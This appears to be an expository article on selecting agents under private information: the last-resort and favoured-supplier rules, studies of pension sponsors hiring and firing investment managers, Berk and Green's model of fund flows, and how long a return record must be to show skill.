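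### Two applicants for every job

A manager assigns a new project each month, and two employees on fixed salaries both want it. Each employee knows whether the project suits him, but the manager does not. *On selecting the right agent* (de Clippel, Eliaz and colleagues, 2021) models this problem with the manager as the principal and the employees as the agents.

1. Each agent privately learns whether he is qualified for the new task. He is qualified with probability $\theta$, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
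2. Each agent decides whether to apply.
3. The principal sees who applied and picks one applicant or nobody.
4. She sees the return, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A qualified agent succeeds with probability $\alpha$, an unqualified one with a lower probability $\beta$.

An agent gains 1 from every job he gets, whatever the outcome, and discounts payoffs by a factor of $\delta$ per round. The principal cannot commit to a selection rule. A task left undone returns 0, so she would rather hire an unqualified agent than nobody.

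Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.9, $\beta$ is 0.3 and $\theta$ is 0.8. If both agents apply for everything, the principal learns nothing from an application and gets 0.78 per round, the same as if she appointed one agent permanently. Ideally she would hire a qualified agent whenever there is one, which is in 96% of rounds, and an unqualified one otherwise. She would then get 0.876 per round, for a policy regret of −0.096. To achieve this, she needs one agent who applies only when he is qualified and another who always applies, so that no task goes undone.

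### The last-resort rule

De Clippel and colleagues propose a rule that gives the two agents these roles and swaps them after certain failures.

- The *last-resort* agent applies in every round.
- The *discerning* agent applies only when he is qualified.
- The principal hires the discerning agent if he applies, and the last-resort agent otherwise.
- If the discerning agent fails, the two swap roles. After any other result they keep them.

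After the first swap, the last-resort agent is always the one who failed most recently. His own results make no difference to him, and he leaves the role only when the other agent fails.

The principal has no reason to break the rule, even if she cares only about the current round. She expects 0.9 from an application by the discerning agent and 0.78 from one by the last-resort agent. She knows that a discerning agent who fails was qualified but unlucky. He still loses his role, because otherwise he could apply for everything at no risk.

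### When an unqualified agent stays silent

Let $V_D$ and $V_L$ be what an agent expects per round as the discerning agent and as the last resort, on a scale where a job in every round is worth 1. Then

$$V_D = \theta\left[(1-\delta) + \delta\alpha V_D + \delta(1-\alpha)V_L\right] + (1-\theta)\,\delta V_D,$$

$$V_L = (1-\theta)\left[(1-\delta) + \delta V_L\right] + \theta\left[\delta\alpha V_L + \delta(1-\alpha)V_D\right].$$

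The discerning agent gets the job when he is qualified and loses his role if he then fails. The last-resort agent gets the job when the discerning agent is unqualified, and he moves up when the discerning agent gets the job and fails. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$V_D - V_L = \frac{(1-\delta)(2\theta-1)}{1-\delta+2\theta\delta(1-\alpha)}.$$

An unqualified discerning agent must prefer silence. If he stays silent, the other agent does the job and the roles stay the same. If he applies, he gets the job but loses his role with probability $1-\beta$. He therefore stays silent if

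$$\delta V_D \ge (1-\delta) + \delta\beta V_D + \delta(1-\beta)V_L, \quad\text{or}\quad V_D - V_L \ge \frac{1-\delta}{\delta(1-\beta)}.$$

Substituting the difference between the two values and solving for $\delta$ gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{\beta + 2\theta(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

In the example the denominator is 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.6 = 1.26, so $\delta$ must be at least about 0.79. With $\delta$ at 0.9, the discerning role is worth 2.46 more jobs than the last-resort role. An unqualified agent who applies gains one job now but has a 70% chance of losing that advantage from the next round on. His expected loss is 1.55 jobs, so he doesn't apply. With $\delta$ at 0.7, the expected loss is 0.71 jobs, so he applies. A qualified agent fails 10% of the time, so at $\delta$ = 0.9 his expected loss from applying is 0.22 jobs, and he always wants to apply.

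De Clippel and colleagues proved that if the condition fails, no other rule can give the principal her ideal return in equilibrium, even if she could commit to it. She cannot shut an agent out, because he will sometimes be the only one qualified. Her harshest penalty is to use him only as a last resort until the other agent fails. She cannot extend the penalty beyond that, because the other agent also needs a reason to be honest.

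### How able the agents must be

The discerning agent works in a share $\theta$ of the rounds and the last-resort agent in the remaining $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ were 0.4, the last-resort agent would get 60% of the jobs, and an agent would gain by failing. The rule can therefore work only if agents are qualified more than half the time.

A $\theta$ slightly above one half is not enough if honest agents sometimes fail. At $\theta$ = 0.55, the discerning role brings an agent only 0.1 more jobs per round, and he soon loses it through bad luck. Even a very patient agent gains only about 0.9 jobs from the role in total, so he would not turn down a job today to keep it.

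| $\theta$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Smallest $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.98 |
| 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.3 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | none |

The last two rows show the effect of less informative failures. When qualified agents fail 30% of the time, honest agents are demoted too often for the better role to be worth protecting.

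If the agents differ in ability, $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ replaces $2\theta$ in the condition, so a stronger agent can make up for a weaker one. With abilities of 0.75 and 0.5, the rule works if $\delta$ is at least 0.95, and the principal gets 0.825 per round instead of 0.75 from the better agent alone. She does not need to know who is better, as long as the sum is high enough. De Clippel, Eliaz and Rozen (2016), in *The Silent Treatment*, an earlier version of this work, contrast this with the bandit problem. In their model, the arms decide whether to make themselves available, and the principal learns what she needs to know from an honest application.

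The rule does not work if everyone knows that one agent succeeds more often than the other when both are qualified. The principal would then want to hire the stronger agent whenever he was qualified, so he would always be the discerning agent and a failure would not hurt him.

Agents who care about success are easier to keep honest. In the longer working paper, *On Selecting the Right Agent* (de Clippel, Eliaz and colleagues, 2019), agents also gain from each success. If that gain equals the gain from getting the job, the smallest $\delta$ in the main example falls from 0.79 to 0.68.

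### More than two agents

With $n$ agents, one is the last resort and the others are discerning. The principal picks at random among the discerning agents who apply. The rule then works if

$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{\alpha + (\alpha-\beta)\pi}, \qquad \pi = \frac{1 - n(1-\theta)^{n-1}}{n-1},$$

where $\pi$ is the difference between a discerning agent's chance of getting the job in a round and the last-resort agent's chance.

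| Agents | Ability below which no rule works | Smallest $\delta$ when $\theta$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.28 | none |

The minimum ability falls as agents join, because the last-resort agent gets a job only if all the others are unqualified. If three agents are each qualified 45% of the time, the last-resort agent gets 30% of the jobs and each of the others gets 35%. But a larger group makes honesty harder to sustain among able agents. In a group of seven, a discerning agent gets only one job in six, so he loses little by becoming the last resort, even though the last-resort agent gets almost no work.

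With three or more agents, other rules sometimes work where the last-resort rule fails. De Clippel and colleagues consider a ranking in which the principal hires the highest-ranked applicant and an agent who fails changes places with the one just below him. Suppose there are three agents who always fail when unqualified and succeed 80% of the time when qualified, and $\delta$ is 5/6. The last-resort rule then works only if the agents are always qualified, while the ranking still works if they are occasionally unqualified. For some other values the last-resort rule works and the ranking does not, and nobody has found a rule that is best for all values.

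### When a bad job is worse than none

Suppose the principal loses 1 when an agent fails, as when a botched repair has to be redone. She then loses 0.4 on average by giving the task to an unqualified agent, so she prefers the outside option of leaving it undone. She now wants each agent to apply only when qualified.

De Clippel and colleagues state in the working paper that no equilibrium in which agents avoid random choices achieves the principal's ideal. Their argument is sound for agents who are qualified less than about 59% of the time. An agent who always applies gets the job whenever the other doesn't apply, so he can be sure of a share $1-\theta$ of the rounds, where $\theta$ is the probability that an agent is qualified. If $\theta$ is 0.5, each agent can secure half the rounds, and the two shares add up to all of them. But the principal's ideal fills only 75% of the rounds, so at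 least one agent would do better by always applying.

The claim is wrong for more able agents. The last step of the proof uses the inequality $2-\theta^2 > 2\theta(2-\theta)$, which fails once $\theta$ exceeds $2-\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.59. One rule that works at $\theta$ = 0.8 and $\delta$ = 0.97 ranks the two agents and gives the job to the higher-ranked applicant. A public lottery then swaps their ranks with a probability that depends on what happened.

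| Event | Chance of a swap |
|---|---|
| The higher-ranked agent gets the job and fails | 50% |
| Nobody applies | 25% |
| The lower-ranked agent gets the job and succeeds | 5% |
| Anything else | 0 |

From the next round on, the higher rank is worth about 4.4 jobs more than the lower one. An unqualified higher-ranked agent who applies gains one job but raises his expected loss from 0.38 jobs to 1.54. An unqualified lower-ranked agent who applies when the other is silent gains about 1.07 jobs but gives up a 25% chance of moving up, which is worth 1.10. Both therefore prefer to apply when qualified and stay silent otherwise. The principal gets the same average return from either applicant, so she loses nothing by following the ranks.

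Honesty is still harder to sustain than before, because the principal now has to give two agents, rather than one, a reason to stay silent. In this example, $\delta$ must be at least 0.86 for any rule to work, compared with 0.79 when an unqualified agent is better than nobody.

### Suppliers who must trust the firm's word

A manufacturer orders a part each month from one of several suppliers. It can tell whether the part is good but cannot prove this in court, so suppliers have to trust it to pay any bonus it promises. Andrews and Barron (2016), in *The Allocation of Future Business*, ask how the manufacturer should share out its orders.

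In each round, everyone sees how valuable each supplier's output would be, and the firm picks one supplier. That supplier decides whether to work, which costs $c$ and raises the chance of success from $p_0$ to $p_1$. The firm and the supplier can pay each other before and after. The other suppliers see who got the order, but not the result or the payments.

If the firm withholds a bonus, the cheated supplier stops working for it, but the others never find out and keep working. The firm therefore loses only that supplier's future output, net of its costs, and will never pay a bonus larger than that. A supplier will also leave rather than pay a fine larger than the value of its future dealings with the firm. The gap between a supplier's payoff after a success and after a failure can therefore be no larger than the value of its own future business, but it must be at least $c/(p_1-p_0)$ to make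 work worthwhile.

In one of Andrews and Barron's examples, a firm has two suppliers. A success is worth 10 to the firm and work costs a supplier 5. A supplier who works succeeds 90% of the time, and one who doesn't work always fails. In 80% of rounds either supplier could do the job, and in the rest only one of them can. To make work worthwhile, a supplier must get at least 5/0.9 = 5.56 more after a success than after a failure. An order is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average, and with a discount factor $\delta$ of 0.7, all future rounds together are worth 2.33 times as much as one round. If the suppliers share the orders equally, each one's orders are worth 2 per round on average, so its future business is worth 2.33 × 2 = 4.67. This is less than 5.56, so the firm would rather lose a supplier than pay a bonus that large, and a supplier who knows this won't work.

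### Orders as a way to make bonuses credible

Andrews and Barron's solution is the *favoured-supplier* rule. The firm picks whichever supplier succeeded most recently among those that could produce the most value in the current round.

A supplier that has just succeeded is then first in line, and in the example its future business is worth 7.30 instead of 4.67. The firm now has enough to lose that its promise of a 5.56 bonus is credible. The lower-ranked supplier's future business is worth only 2.04, but it has the same reason to work when it gets an order, because a success would move it to first place.

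Past success does not predict which supplier will do better next time. All suppliers draw their productivity from the same distribution, and in equilibrium they all put in effort, so success is a matter of luck. The firm expects the same output from two equally productive suppliers, so it can choose between them in a way that keeps a promise it has already made.

A supplier that succeeds moves to the top of the ranking, and those that were above it each drop one place. Failure does not change the ranking, so the top supplier can fail ten times in a row and still get every order that it could fill as well as anyone else. It loses first place only when a rival gets an order by being more productive in that round and then succeeds.

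The firm need not drop a supplier for failing, because it can charge a fine or pay less on the next order instead. If it also took away future orders, the supplier would have less to lose by refusing to pay the fine.

The ranking favours recent successes over older ones because of discounting. The firm's promise of a bonus was credible because of the orders expected to follow. An order today adds more to the credibility of a promise made last month than to that of one made two years ago.

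### When the ranking does better

Instead of ranking suppliers, the firm could ignore history and pick at random among equally productive ones. Andrews and Barron proved that the favoured-supplier rule gets every supplier to work at strictly lower values of $\delta$ than any rule that ignores history. In the example, the ranking needs $\delta$ to be at least 0.63, while random choice needs at least 0.74. Between these values, the firm can get full effort only by taking past success into account.

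The advantage comes entirely from ties, because without a tie the most productive supplier gets the order anyway. If both suppliers can do the job in 50% of rounds instead of 80%, the ranking requires $\delta$ to be at least 0.69, and if they can do it in only 20%, at least 0.72. If both could do every job, the firm could give all its orders to one supplier.

Andrews and Barron show that when productivity takes several values, no other rule works at a lower $\delta$ as long as those values are not too far apart. If productivities vary continuously, there are no ties, so the firm can favour a past success only by passing over a better supplier. Barron and Powell (2019), in *Policies in Relational Contracts*, find that this can still be the best policy when agents cannot coordinate to punish a principal who breaks her word.

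The case studies that Andrews and Barron cite fit the rule but do not prove that firms follow it. In the 1980s Toyota gave more business to suppliers that had performed well, but a firm would also do this if it took good results as evidence of ability. Honda's practice is stronger evidence for the rule. When a supplier performs poorly, Honda imposes burdens such as extra shifts and close scrutiny rather than immediately taking business away. A firm judging ability would usually count failures against a supplier, although it might overlook one failure in a long record.

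### What the principal remembers and who must see it

The two rules use opposite parts of the record.

| | Last-resort rule | Favoured-supplier rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the principal remembers | who failed most recently | the order of the suppliers' latest successes |
| What she ignores | successes | failures |
| How an agent loses its place | by failing | by a rival's success |
| Can she pay for results? | no | yes, but only if the agent trusts her |

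The manager in de Clippel and colleagues' model cannot pay for results, so she can punish agents only by taking away future work. She does not need to reward the last-resort agent for succeeding, because he is supposed to apply whether or not he is qualified. The manufacturer can punish failures with money, but it needs future orders to make its bonuses credible, and it must also give lower-ranked suppliers a reason to work.

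The rules also differ in who needs to know the record. Under the last-resort rule, the agents do not need to see the returns, but both must know who the last resort is. If each thought it was himself, both would apply for everything, and if each thought it was the other, some tasks would go undone. De Clippel and colleagues point out in the working paper that the principal can announce the next last-resort agent and has no reason to lie.

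A supplier, by contrast, needs to see only its own dealings, because after a success it knows that it is now first in line. If suppliers could see all of the firm's dealings, the ranking would be unnecessary. They could all stop working for the firm if it cheated one of them, so cheating would risk the value of all its future orders. In the example, the bonus would then be credible whenever $\delta$ is at least 0.58, however the firm shared out the work.

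## Pension plans that hire and fire investment managers

The manufacturer in Andrews and Barron's model gives its next order to the supplier that succeeded most recently, even though the success was luck. Pension plans also hire managers who have just done well, but they expect the good returns to continue. Researchers can test that expectation because commercial databases record managers' returns whether or not a particular plan hired them.

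The *plan sponsor* is the organisation in charge of the money, such as an employer, a state or a university. It decides how much to invest in each kind of asset, such as shares in small American companies, and then looks for outside firms to run each part. Usually it publishes a request for proposals, draws up a shortlist with a consultant's help, and hears presentations from the shortlisted firms. The sponsor is the principal and the investment firms are the agents. The outside option is a fund that tracks the index for the same kind of asset, and a manager's *excess return* is his return minus the index's.

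### Returns before and after a switch

Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, examined the decisions of 3,400 sponsors between 1994 and 2003. Sponsors hired managers after large positive excess returns, but those managers did not deliver positive excess returns afterwards. Sponsors fired managers for many reasons, including poor returns. The fired managers' later excess returns were typically indistinguishable from zero, and in some cases positive.

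In a May 2006 draft of the paper that LeCompte summarised, newly hired managers of domestic shares had beaten the index by 12.0% over the three years before hiring, and beat it by 0.7% over the three years after. Drafts of the paper used slightly different samples, so their percentages are only a rough guide to the size of the drop.

Judging a switch requires comparing the new manager with the old one over the same period. Goyal and Wahal did this for a sample of *round trips*, in which a sponsor fired one manager and hired another. They found that the sponsors' excess returns would have been no different if they had kept the managers they fired. Press reports on the research were harsher. AZ Big Media's *Changing Investment Management Firms Costly* reported that sponsors would have earned more by staying, and Institutional Investor's *The Futility of the Chase* reported that after three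 years the fired managers were 3.3 points above their benchmarks and the hired ones 1 point above. The published round-trip comparison supports the milder conclusion that staying would have made no difference.

Switching managers costs a plan sponsor money even if the old and new managers do equally well, because the sponsor has to sell one portfolio and buy another. Jones and Martinez, in *Institutional Investor Expectations, Manager Performance, and Fund Flows*, cite a cost of 1% to 2% of the assets, which is $1 million to $2 million on a $100 million account.

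*Absence of Value* (Stewart, Neumann and colleagues, 2009) reached a more negative result from 80,000 yearly observations of investment products between 1984 and 2007. Products that received money from sponsors later did worse than products that lost it. This method counts every movement of money, including additions to existing accounts, so its results can differ from those of comparing one fired manager with one replacement. Fleischman (2022), in *Data on fired managers' performance may improve investments*, reports Stewart's estimate that poor selection cost institutional investors $170 billion between 1985 and 2006.

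### Feedback that sponsors do not use

A pension plan can look up what a manager earned after it fired him, so it has close to full feedback, much more than the principals in most bandit models get. In surveys from 2004, 2014 and 2016, Stewart found that professional investors were confident that they chose well but didn't study the managers they dropped.

Stewart blames the way sponsors report returns. The quarterly report lists only the current managers, so a manager's bad record disappears from it when the sponsor fires him. If a sponsor replaces a manager who trailed the index by 5 points with one who beat it by 5 points for other clients, the report's average improves at once, but the plan has not earned anything extra. Stewart recommends using the fired managers as a benchmark for the new ones.

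The round-trip comparison also leaves out the effect of a firing on other managers, whom Wahal told Institutional Investor it can discipline when the fired manager is a consistent loser. The fired manager's later returns come from accounts with other clients, who could also fire him, so the comparison is closer to external regret than to policy regret. It can't measure how hard managers would work if sponsors never fired anyone.

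### Connections between sponsors and managers

*Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2024) compares the managers that sponsors hired with those they could have hired instead. It covers 5,245 decisions by 1,336 American sponsors between 2002 and 2017, which moved more than $1.1 trillion. The candidates for each decision were the firms that offered the same type of product at the time and had a three-year record. There were usually dozens of them, and the average candidate had just under a 1% chance of being hired.

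A connection between people at the sponsor and people at the investment firm raised the firm's chances of being hired by almost as much as good past returns did. These connections were identified from career histories, board memberships and similar records.

| Difference between two candidates | Increase in the chance of being hired |
|---|---|
| Connection to the sponsor | 18% |
| Connection to the sponsor's consultant | 18% |
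| Strong connection to the sponsor | 69% |
| Past returns at the 75th percentile instead of the 25th | 29% |
| Earlier job for the same sponsor | almost fivefold |

These are increases on a small base. An 18% increase raises a chance of 0.96% to about 1.13%.

Because connected firms might just be better, Goyal and colleagues compared each firm with itself across different searches, which removes any fixed difference in quality. They also found that connections mattered mostly for firms with less than $10 billion under management, especially when a sponsor hired the firm for the first time. If good sponsors merely tended to know good firms, the effect would probably be strongest among large, established firms.

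Goyal and colleagues found no sign that sponsors choose better among managers they know than among strangers, as they should if a connection revealed something useful about a manager that past returns did not. Connected managers also did not charge lower fees or deliver steadier returns.

The hired managers had beaten the alternatives by 3.71 percentage points over the three years before the decision, but did 0.93 points worse over the next three. The whole shortfall came from public pension plans, whose choices did 1.17 points worse than the alternatives, while other sponsors' choices did about as well. For an average mandate of $187 million in shares, a shortfall of 0.93% is about $1.7 million over three years.

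In *Picking Partners* (abstract reproduced by The Evidence-Based Investor), the same three researchers studied more than 100,000 commitments to private equity funds between 1990 and 2019. These investors also chased good records, but they often chose first-time managers with no record, who went on to do worse. Accepting lower returns from untried managers may make sense for investors who can learn which ones are good and invest with them again. These investors did tend to return to the same managers, but doing so did not help them pick better funds, so there is little sign that they benefited from trying new ones.

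### How money can use up a manager's advantage

Evidence that past winners do no better after hiring does not prove that their earlier returns were luck. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, showed that the same pattern can arise when managers differ greatly in skill and investors are fully rational.

Their model assumes that each manager has an unknown ability, defined as the average excess return he earns before costs and fees, and that investors learn about it from his results. It also assumes that active management becomes more expensive per dollar as a fund grows, because the manager runs out of good ideas and his larger trades move prices against him.

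Let $\phi_t$ be the ability that investors expect after $t$ years, $q_t$ the size of the fund, $C(q_t)$ the total cost of running it and $f$ the fee as a share of the fund. Money flows in or out until

$$\phi_t = \frac{C(q_t)}{q_t} + f,$$

so that expected ability equals the cost per dollar plus the fee. If expected ability were higher, investors would expect to beat the index and would add money, which raises the cost per dollar. If it were lower, they would withdraw money until the cost had fallen far enough.

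Investors who see an excess return of $r_t$, after costs and fees, revise their estimate by

$$\phi_t = \phi_{t-1} + \frac{\omega}{\gamma + t\omega}\, r_t,$$

where $\omega$ measures how precise one year's return is and $\gamma$ measures how sure investors were at the start. Berk and Green set $\gamma$ at 277 and $\omega$ at 25, so in the first year investors move their estimate by 25/302, or 8.3%, of the excess return. By the tenth year they move it by only 4.7%.

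Suppose a new manager has an expected ability of 6.5% and charges 1.5%, using Berk and Green's figures, and the cost per dollar rises by one percentage point for every $100 million in the fund. The fund then grows to $500 million, where costs take the remaining 5%. The table shows what happens after one very good or very bad year.

| First-year excess return | Expected ability | Cost per dollar | Fee | Fund size | Expected excess return for investors |
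|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 6.5% | 5.0% | 1.5% | $500 million | 0 |
| +20% | 8.16% | 6.66% | 1.5% | $666 million | 0 |
| −20% | 4.84% | 3.34% | 1.5% | $334 million | 0 |

Investors were right to move money to the successful manager, who is probably more able than they had thought. But they expect no extra return, because the fund's growth has used up his advantage. The manager benefits, because his fee income rises from $7.5 million to $10 million.

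Managers can earn even more by putting part of the fund into the index. In the first row, the manager could let the fund grow to $704 million, with $325 million invested actively and the other $379 million, more than half of the fund, in the index. The active part would cost less to run than a fully active fund, and it would beat the index by enough to cover his fee on the whole fund. Investors would still expect to match the index, and he would collect $10.6 million.

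Berk and Green estimate that about 80% of managers can earn more than their fee on the first dollar they manage. This assumes that ability averages 6.5% with a standard deviation of 6%, values they chose so that their model matched how often funds close and how strongly investors react to returns. The estimate therefore depends on investors reacting sensibly. If they chase returns for some other reason, a strong reaction is not evidence of skill.

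Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model wrongly accounts for changes in a fund's size that come from its own returns. For example, a $500 million fund that gains 20% is worth $600 million before anyone adds money. In Farnsworth's alternative, managers claim they can forecast returns from public information, and investors gradually learn whether they can.

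The model also assumes many small investors, none of whom can bargain. *Scale Economies Bargaining Power and Investment Performance* (2023) compares the model's predictions with the experience of pension plans large enough to bargain. CalSTRS, the California teachers' pension fund, had more than $314.8 billion in May 2022 and attributes part of its cost savings to managing money itself. If such a plan persuaded the manager in the first row to charge it 1% instead of 1.5%, the plan could expect to beat the index by 0.5% a year.

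### Telling skill from useless selection

In Berk and Green's model, a sponsor gains nothing by choosing carefully, even though skill is real. The manager in the bottom row of the table is probably less able than the one above him, but he now runs a smaller fund at a lower cost, so the next dollar does equally well with either. A fired manager should therefore do as well as his replacement, as Goyal and Wahal found. The same would be true if neither manager had any skill, so the round trips show that the selection did not help the sponsors but leave open whether the managers were skilled.

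If money flows have used up a skilled manager's advantage, he matches the index after fees, so he beats it before fees by the amount of the fee. A manager without skill matches the index before fees and trails it after them. With a fee of 0.5% a year, the two cases differ by 1.5 percentage points over three years. In principle, a large sample can detect this difference. For example, Goyal and colleagues' estimate of −0.93 points has a standard error of about 0.35. But an index that fits a manager's style slightly badly could produce a gap of the same size.

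If two managers have equally good records and only one takes in new money, Berk and Green's model predicts that the other will keep beating the index. If the records were luck, both will fall back. A draft abstract by Busse, Goyal and Wahal, reproduced in Institutional Investor, covers 6,260 institutional portfolios between 1991 and 2004. The best domestic share portfolios kept beating their benchmarks for up to a year and the best bond portfolios for up to three, which luck alone would not produce. Top performers then attracted money, and their excess returns fell sharply the following year. This fits the model, but any luck in their records would also have faded by then, so testing the effect of growth would require a comparison with similar managers who did not grow.

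Goyal and colleagues doubt that growth in a manager's assets explains their results. The median mandate in their sample was only 0.1% of the manager's assets, and they cite research by Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor that did not find costs rising as an individual fund grows. Costs may still rise when many managers pursue the same style, but Goyal and colleagues compared managers within a style.

**Gains in dollars.** A percentage return does not reflect the size of the fund. In the example, the successful manager's expected gain over the index, after costs but before his fee, rises from $7.5 million to $10 million a year, while his percentage gain stays at 1.5%. A fund whose manager had no skill would add nothing at any size.

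### What sponsors expect and what they do

Rational investors in Berk and Green's model expect every manager to do equally well in the future. Jones and Martinez tested this directly with surveys by the research firm Greenwich Associates from 1999 to 2011. Sponsors holding about half of all institutional investments in American shares scored their managers on recent returns, expected future returns and qualities such as clear decision-making. Jones and Martinez matched the answers to the later returns of 232 investment firms.

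Sponsors expected better performance from managers with higher past returns. A manager at the 75th percentile for past returns ranked 24 percentiles higher in sponsors' expectations than one at the 25th. Neither past returns nor sponsors' expectations reliably predicted how managers performed over the next one or two years.

The sponsors did not act on their expectations. Going from the lowest to the highest past returns brought a manager about 30% more assets, while a similar rise in expected returns had little or no separate effect. Consultants' recommendations also attracted far more money than their effect on sponsors' expectations would explain.

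Jones and Martinez argue that this happens because the officials who choose managers must answer to trustees. An official can defend hiring a manager with a good record and a consultant's approval, even if the decision turns out badly, but can't defend a bad decision based on private opinion. The official is therefore an agent too, and the trustees judge the choice partly by how easy it is to justify.

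In *Why do institutional plan sponsors hire and fire their investment managers?*, Knittel, Heisler and colleagues (2004) found that the flow of money depended most on how consistently a manager had beaten the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, over several periods. The size of the margin mattered less. By that standard, a manager who narrowly beat the index over one, three and five years looks better than one who beat it by a wide margin over two of those periods and fell just short over the third. The first record is easier to defend, but it isn't necessarily better evidence of skill.

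These results are evidence against sponsors reasoning as Berk and Green's investors do. The model's outcome could still hold, because money that follows past returns for any reason makes successful funds larger.

### The index fund after fees

Databases of institutional managers usually record returns before management fees, which makes the managers look better in a comparison with an index fund. Goyal and colleagues describe a typical fee schedule of 0.60% a year on a mandate under $20 million, 0.50% up to $40 million and 0.40% above that. If the 0.7% in the 2006 draft is before fees, a sponsor who pays 0.50% a year would trail the index by 0.8 points after three years. The index fund's own fees, which are seldom zero, would narrow the gap a little.

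The sponsor also pays for consultants and searches, and it loses 1% to 2% of the assets it moves whenever it changes managers. In an earlier sample of Stewart's, about 8% of assets changed managers each year, so the moves cost roughly 0.1% of the whole fund annually. A sponsor could avoid nearly all of these costs by holding the index fund.

On average, the sponsors in these studies did not gain from choosing active managers over the index fund. Even in Berk and Green's model, which assumes that moving money costs nothing, a small investor can expect only to match the index after fees. A rule like the one Collina and colleagues designed for an endowment, which includes the index fund among its options, would guarantee a sponsor about as much as the index in the long run. Few sponsors in the data used these searches to buy the index. Goyal and colleagues found only 60 mandates for pure index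 funds, which they excluded from their analysis.

### Markets in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what the assets pay and so can tell whether a good return is evidence about the manager. *Competition in Portfolio Management* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2015) describes an experimental market with about 100 participants that ran for six weeks. Each investor received assets and allocated them to one or more of 32 managers, who traded them on the investor's behalf.

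The theory behind the experiment predicts that competition makes managers specialise. Suppose the economy can end up in a boom or a slump. One manager offers a portfolio that pays only in a boom, another offers one that pays only in a slump, and each investor buys the mix that suits her. Economists call assets that pay in only one outcome Arrow–Debreu securities. Investors have no reason to consider which manager did better last time, because that depended on whether there was a boom.

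Prices and choices broadly followed the theory, and managers whose portfolios came closer to paying off in only one outcome attracted more money. But Asparouhova and colleagues found that money also flowed to managers with better recent returns, which the theory does not explain. After a boom, the manager who bet on a boom has the best record but has shown no more skill than the others. When a few managers held most of the money, market prices moved further from the theory's predictions.

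The experiment suggests that people follow past returns even when those returns carry no information about skill. It doesn't show whether they do the same when choosing among real managers, whose returns may carry some.

In *An experimental study of the impact of competition for Other People's Money* (Agranov, Bisin and Schotter, 2014), managers competed for investors' money and earned most of their pay only on returns above a set level, much like fund managers who share in gains but not in losses. This combination led managers to take inefficient risks, both in theory and in the laboratory.

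Agranov and colleagues then tried several changes to the rules, including showing investors the contracts that managers offered and having managers share some of the investors' risk. In theory, each change should have led managers to put the money in safe assets, but in practice showing investors the contracts worked best. Managers also took more risk with investors' money than with their own, even when this benefited neither side. In Collina and colleagues' model, by contrast, managers choose only how hard to work, so competition can increase their effort but not the risk they take.

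## Managers without skill who produce good returns

A pension plan learns little about a manager's skill from his last three years of returns, even if nobody is trying to mislead it. Luck alone produces many good three-year records, and a manager who sets out to fake a good record can keep it up for much longer.

### How long a record has to be

Suppose a manager beats the index by 2 percentage points a year on average, and his yearly results vary around that average with a standard deviation of 4 points. Dividing the first number by the second gives his *information ratio*, here 0.5. Over $n$ years good and bad luck partly cancel, so the standard deviation of his average result falls to $4/\sqrt{n}$. The *t-statistic* is the average divided by that smaller figure. With $\mu$ for the mean excess return and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation,

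$$t = \frac{\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\,\sqrt{n}.$$

The t-statistic is the information ratio times the square root of the number of years. Statisticians usually ask for a value of about 2, which a manager without skill reaches about 2% of the time. Reaching 2 takes $(2/\text{ratio})^2$ years.

| Information ratio | Years to reach $t = 2$ |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 44 |
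| 0.2 | 100 |

These figures assume average luck, so half of the managers with a ratio of 0.5 will have a t-statistic below 2 after 16 years. For an 80% chance of reaching 2, such a manager needs about 32 years. Using monthly returns doesn't shorten the wait. A month has a twelfth of the yearly mean but $1/\sqrt{12}$ of the yearly standard deviation, so the monthly ratio is $1/\sqrt{12}$ of the yearly one, which cancels the gain from having 12 times as many observations.

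After three years, the manager in the example has an average t-statistic of 0.87. A manager without skill does at least that well 19% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the index is the right comparison. If the index leaves out something that drives the manager's returns, a longer record only makes the wrong answer look more certain. *Generalized Information Ratio* (2018) uses simulated funds to study this problem.

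### The best of many records

Sponsors rarely look at a single manager. Foster, Stine and Young (2011) point out in *A Markov Test for Alpha* that if an investor tests 100 funds at the 5% level and none can beat the market, about five will still look significant. Suppose 100 managers have no skill and their results vary by 4 points a year, as before. On average, the best of them will beat the index by 5.8 points a year over three years, nearly three times what the skilled manager in the example can expect. About one in 24 will beat it by at least 12 points in total, which was the average lead of newly hired managers in Goyal and Wahal's draft.

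The simplest correction, the *Bonferroni rule*, divides the significance level by the number of candidates. For 100 managers, 5% becomes 0.05%, and the t-statistic must reach about 3.5 instead of 2. A manager with an information ratio of 0.5 then needs 48 years of returns to reach that threshold.

Skilled managers also seem to be rare. Barras and colleagues (2010), as reported in *The fair reward problem* (2019), estimated that 75.4% of funds had just enough skill to cover their costs, 24% had too little, and 0.6% had more than enough. Out of 1,000 such funds, 6 would have more than enough. If those 6 have a ratio of 0.5, about 3 of them would reach a t-statistic of 2 after 16 years, and so would about 17 of the 754 that only cover their costs. If an investor bought every fund that passed, about one in seven would have more than enough skill to cover its costs.

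Skill is even harder to judge in venture capital, because a few enormous successes provide most of the returns. Suppose one start-up in a hundred is a huge success and each fund backs 20 start-ups. By chance alone, 18% of funds will back at least one huge success. A fund that is twice as good at spotting them has a 33% chance of doing so, so a single success is weak evidence of skill. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) proposes comparing investors' rankings with the rankings that random allocation would produce.

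### A record that anyone can copy

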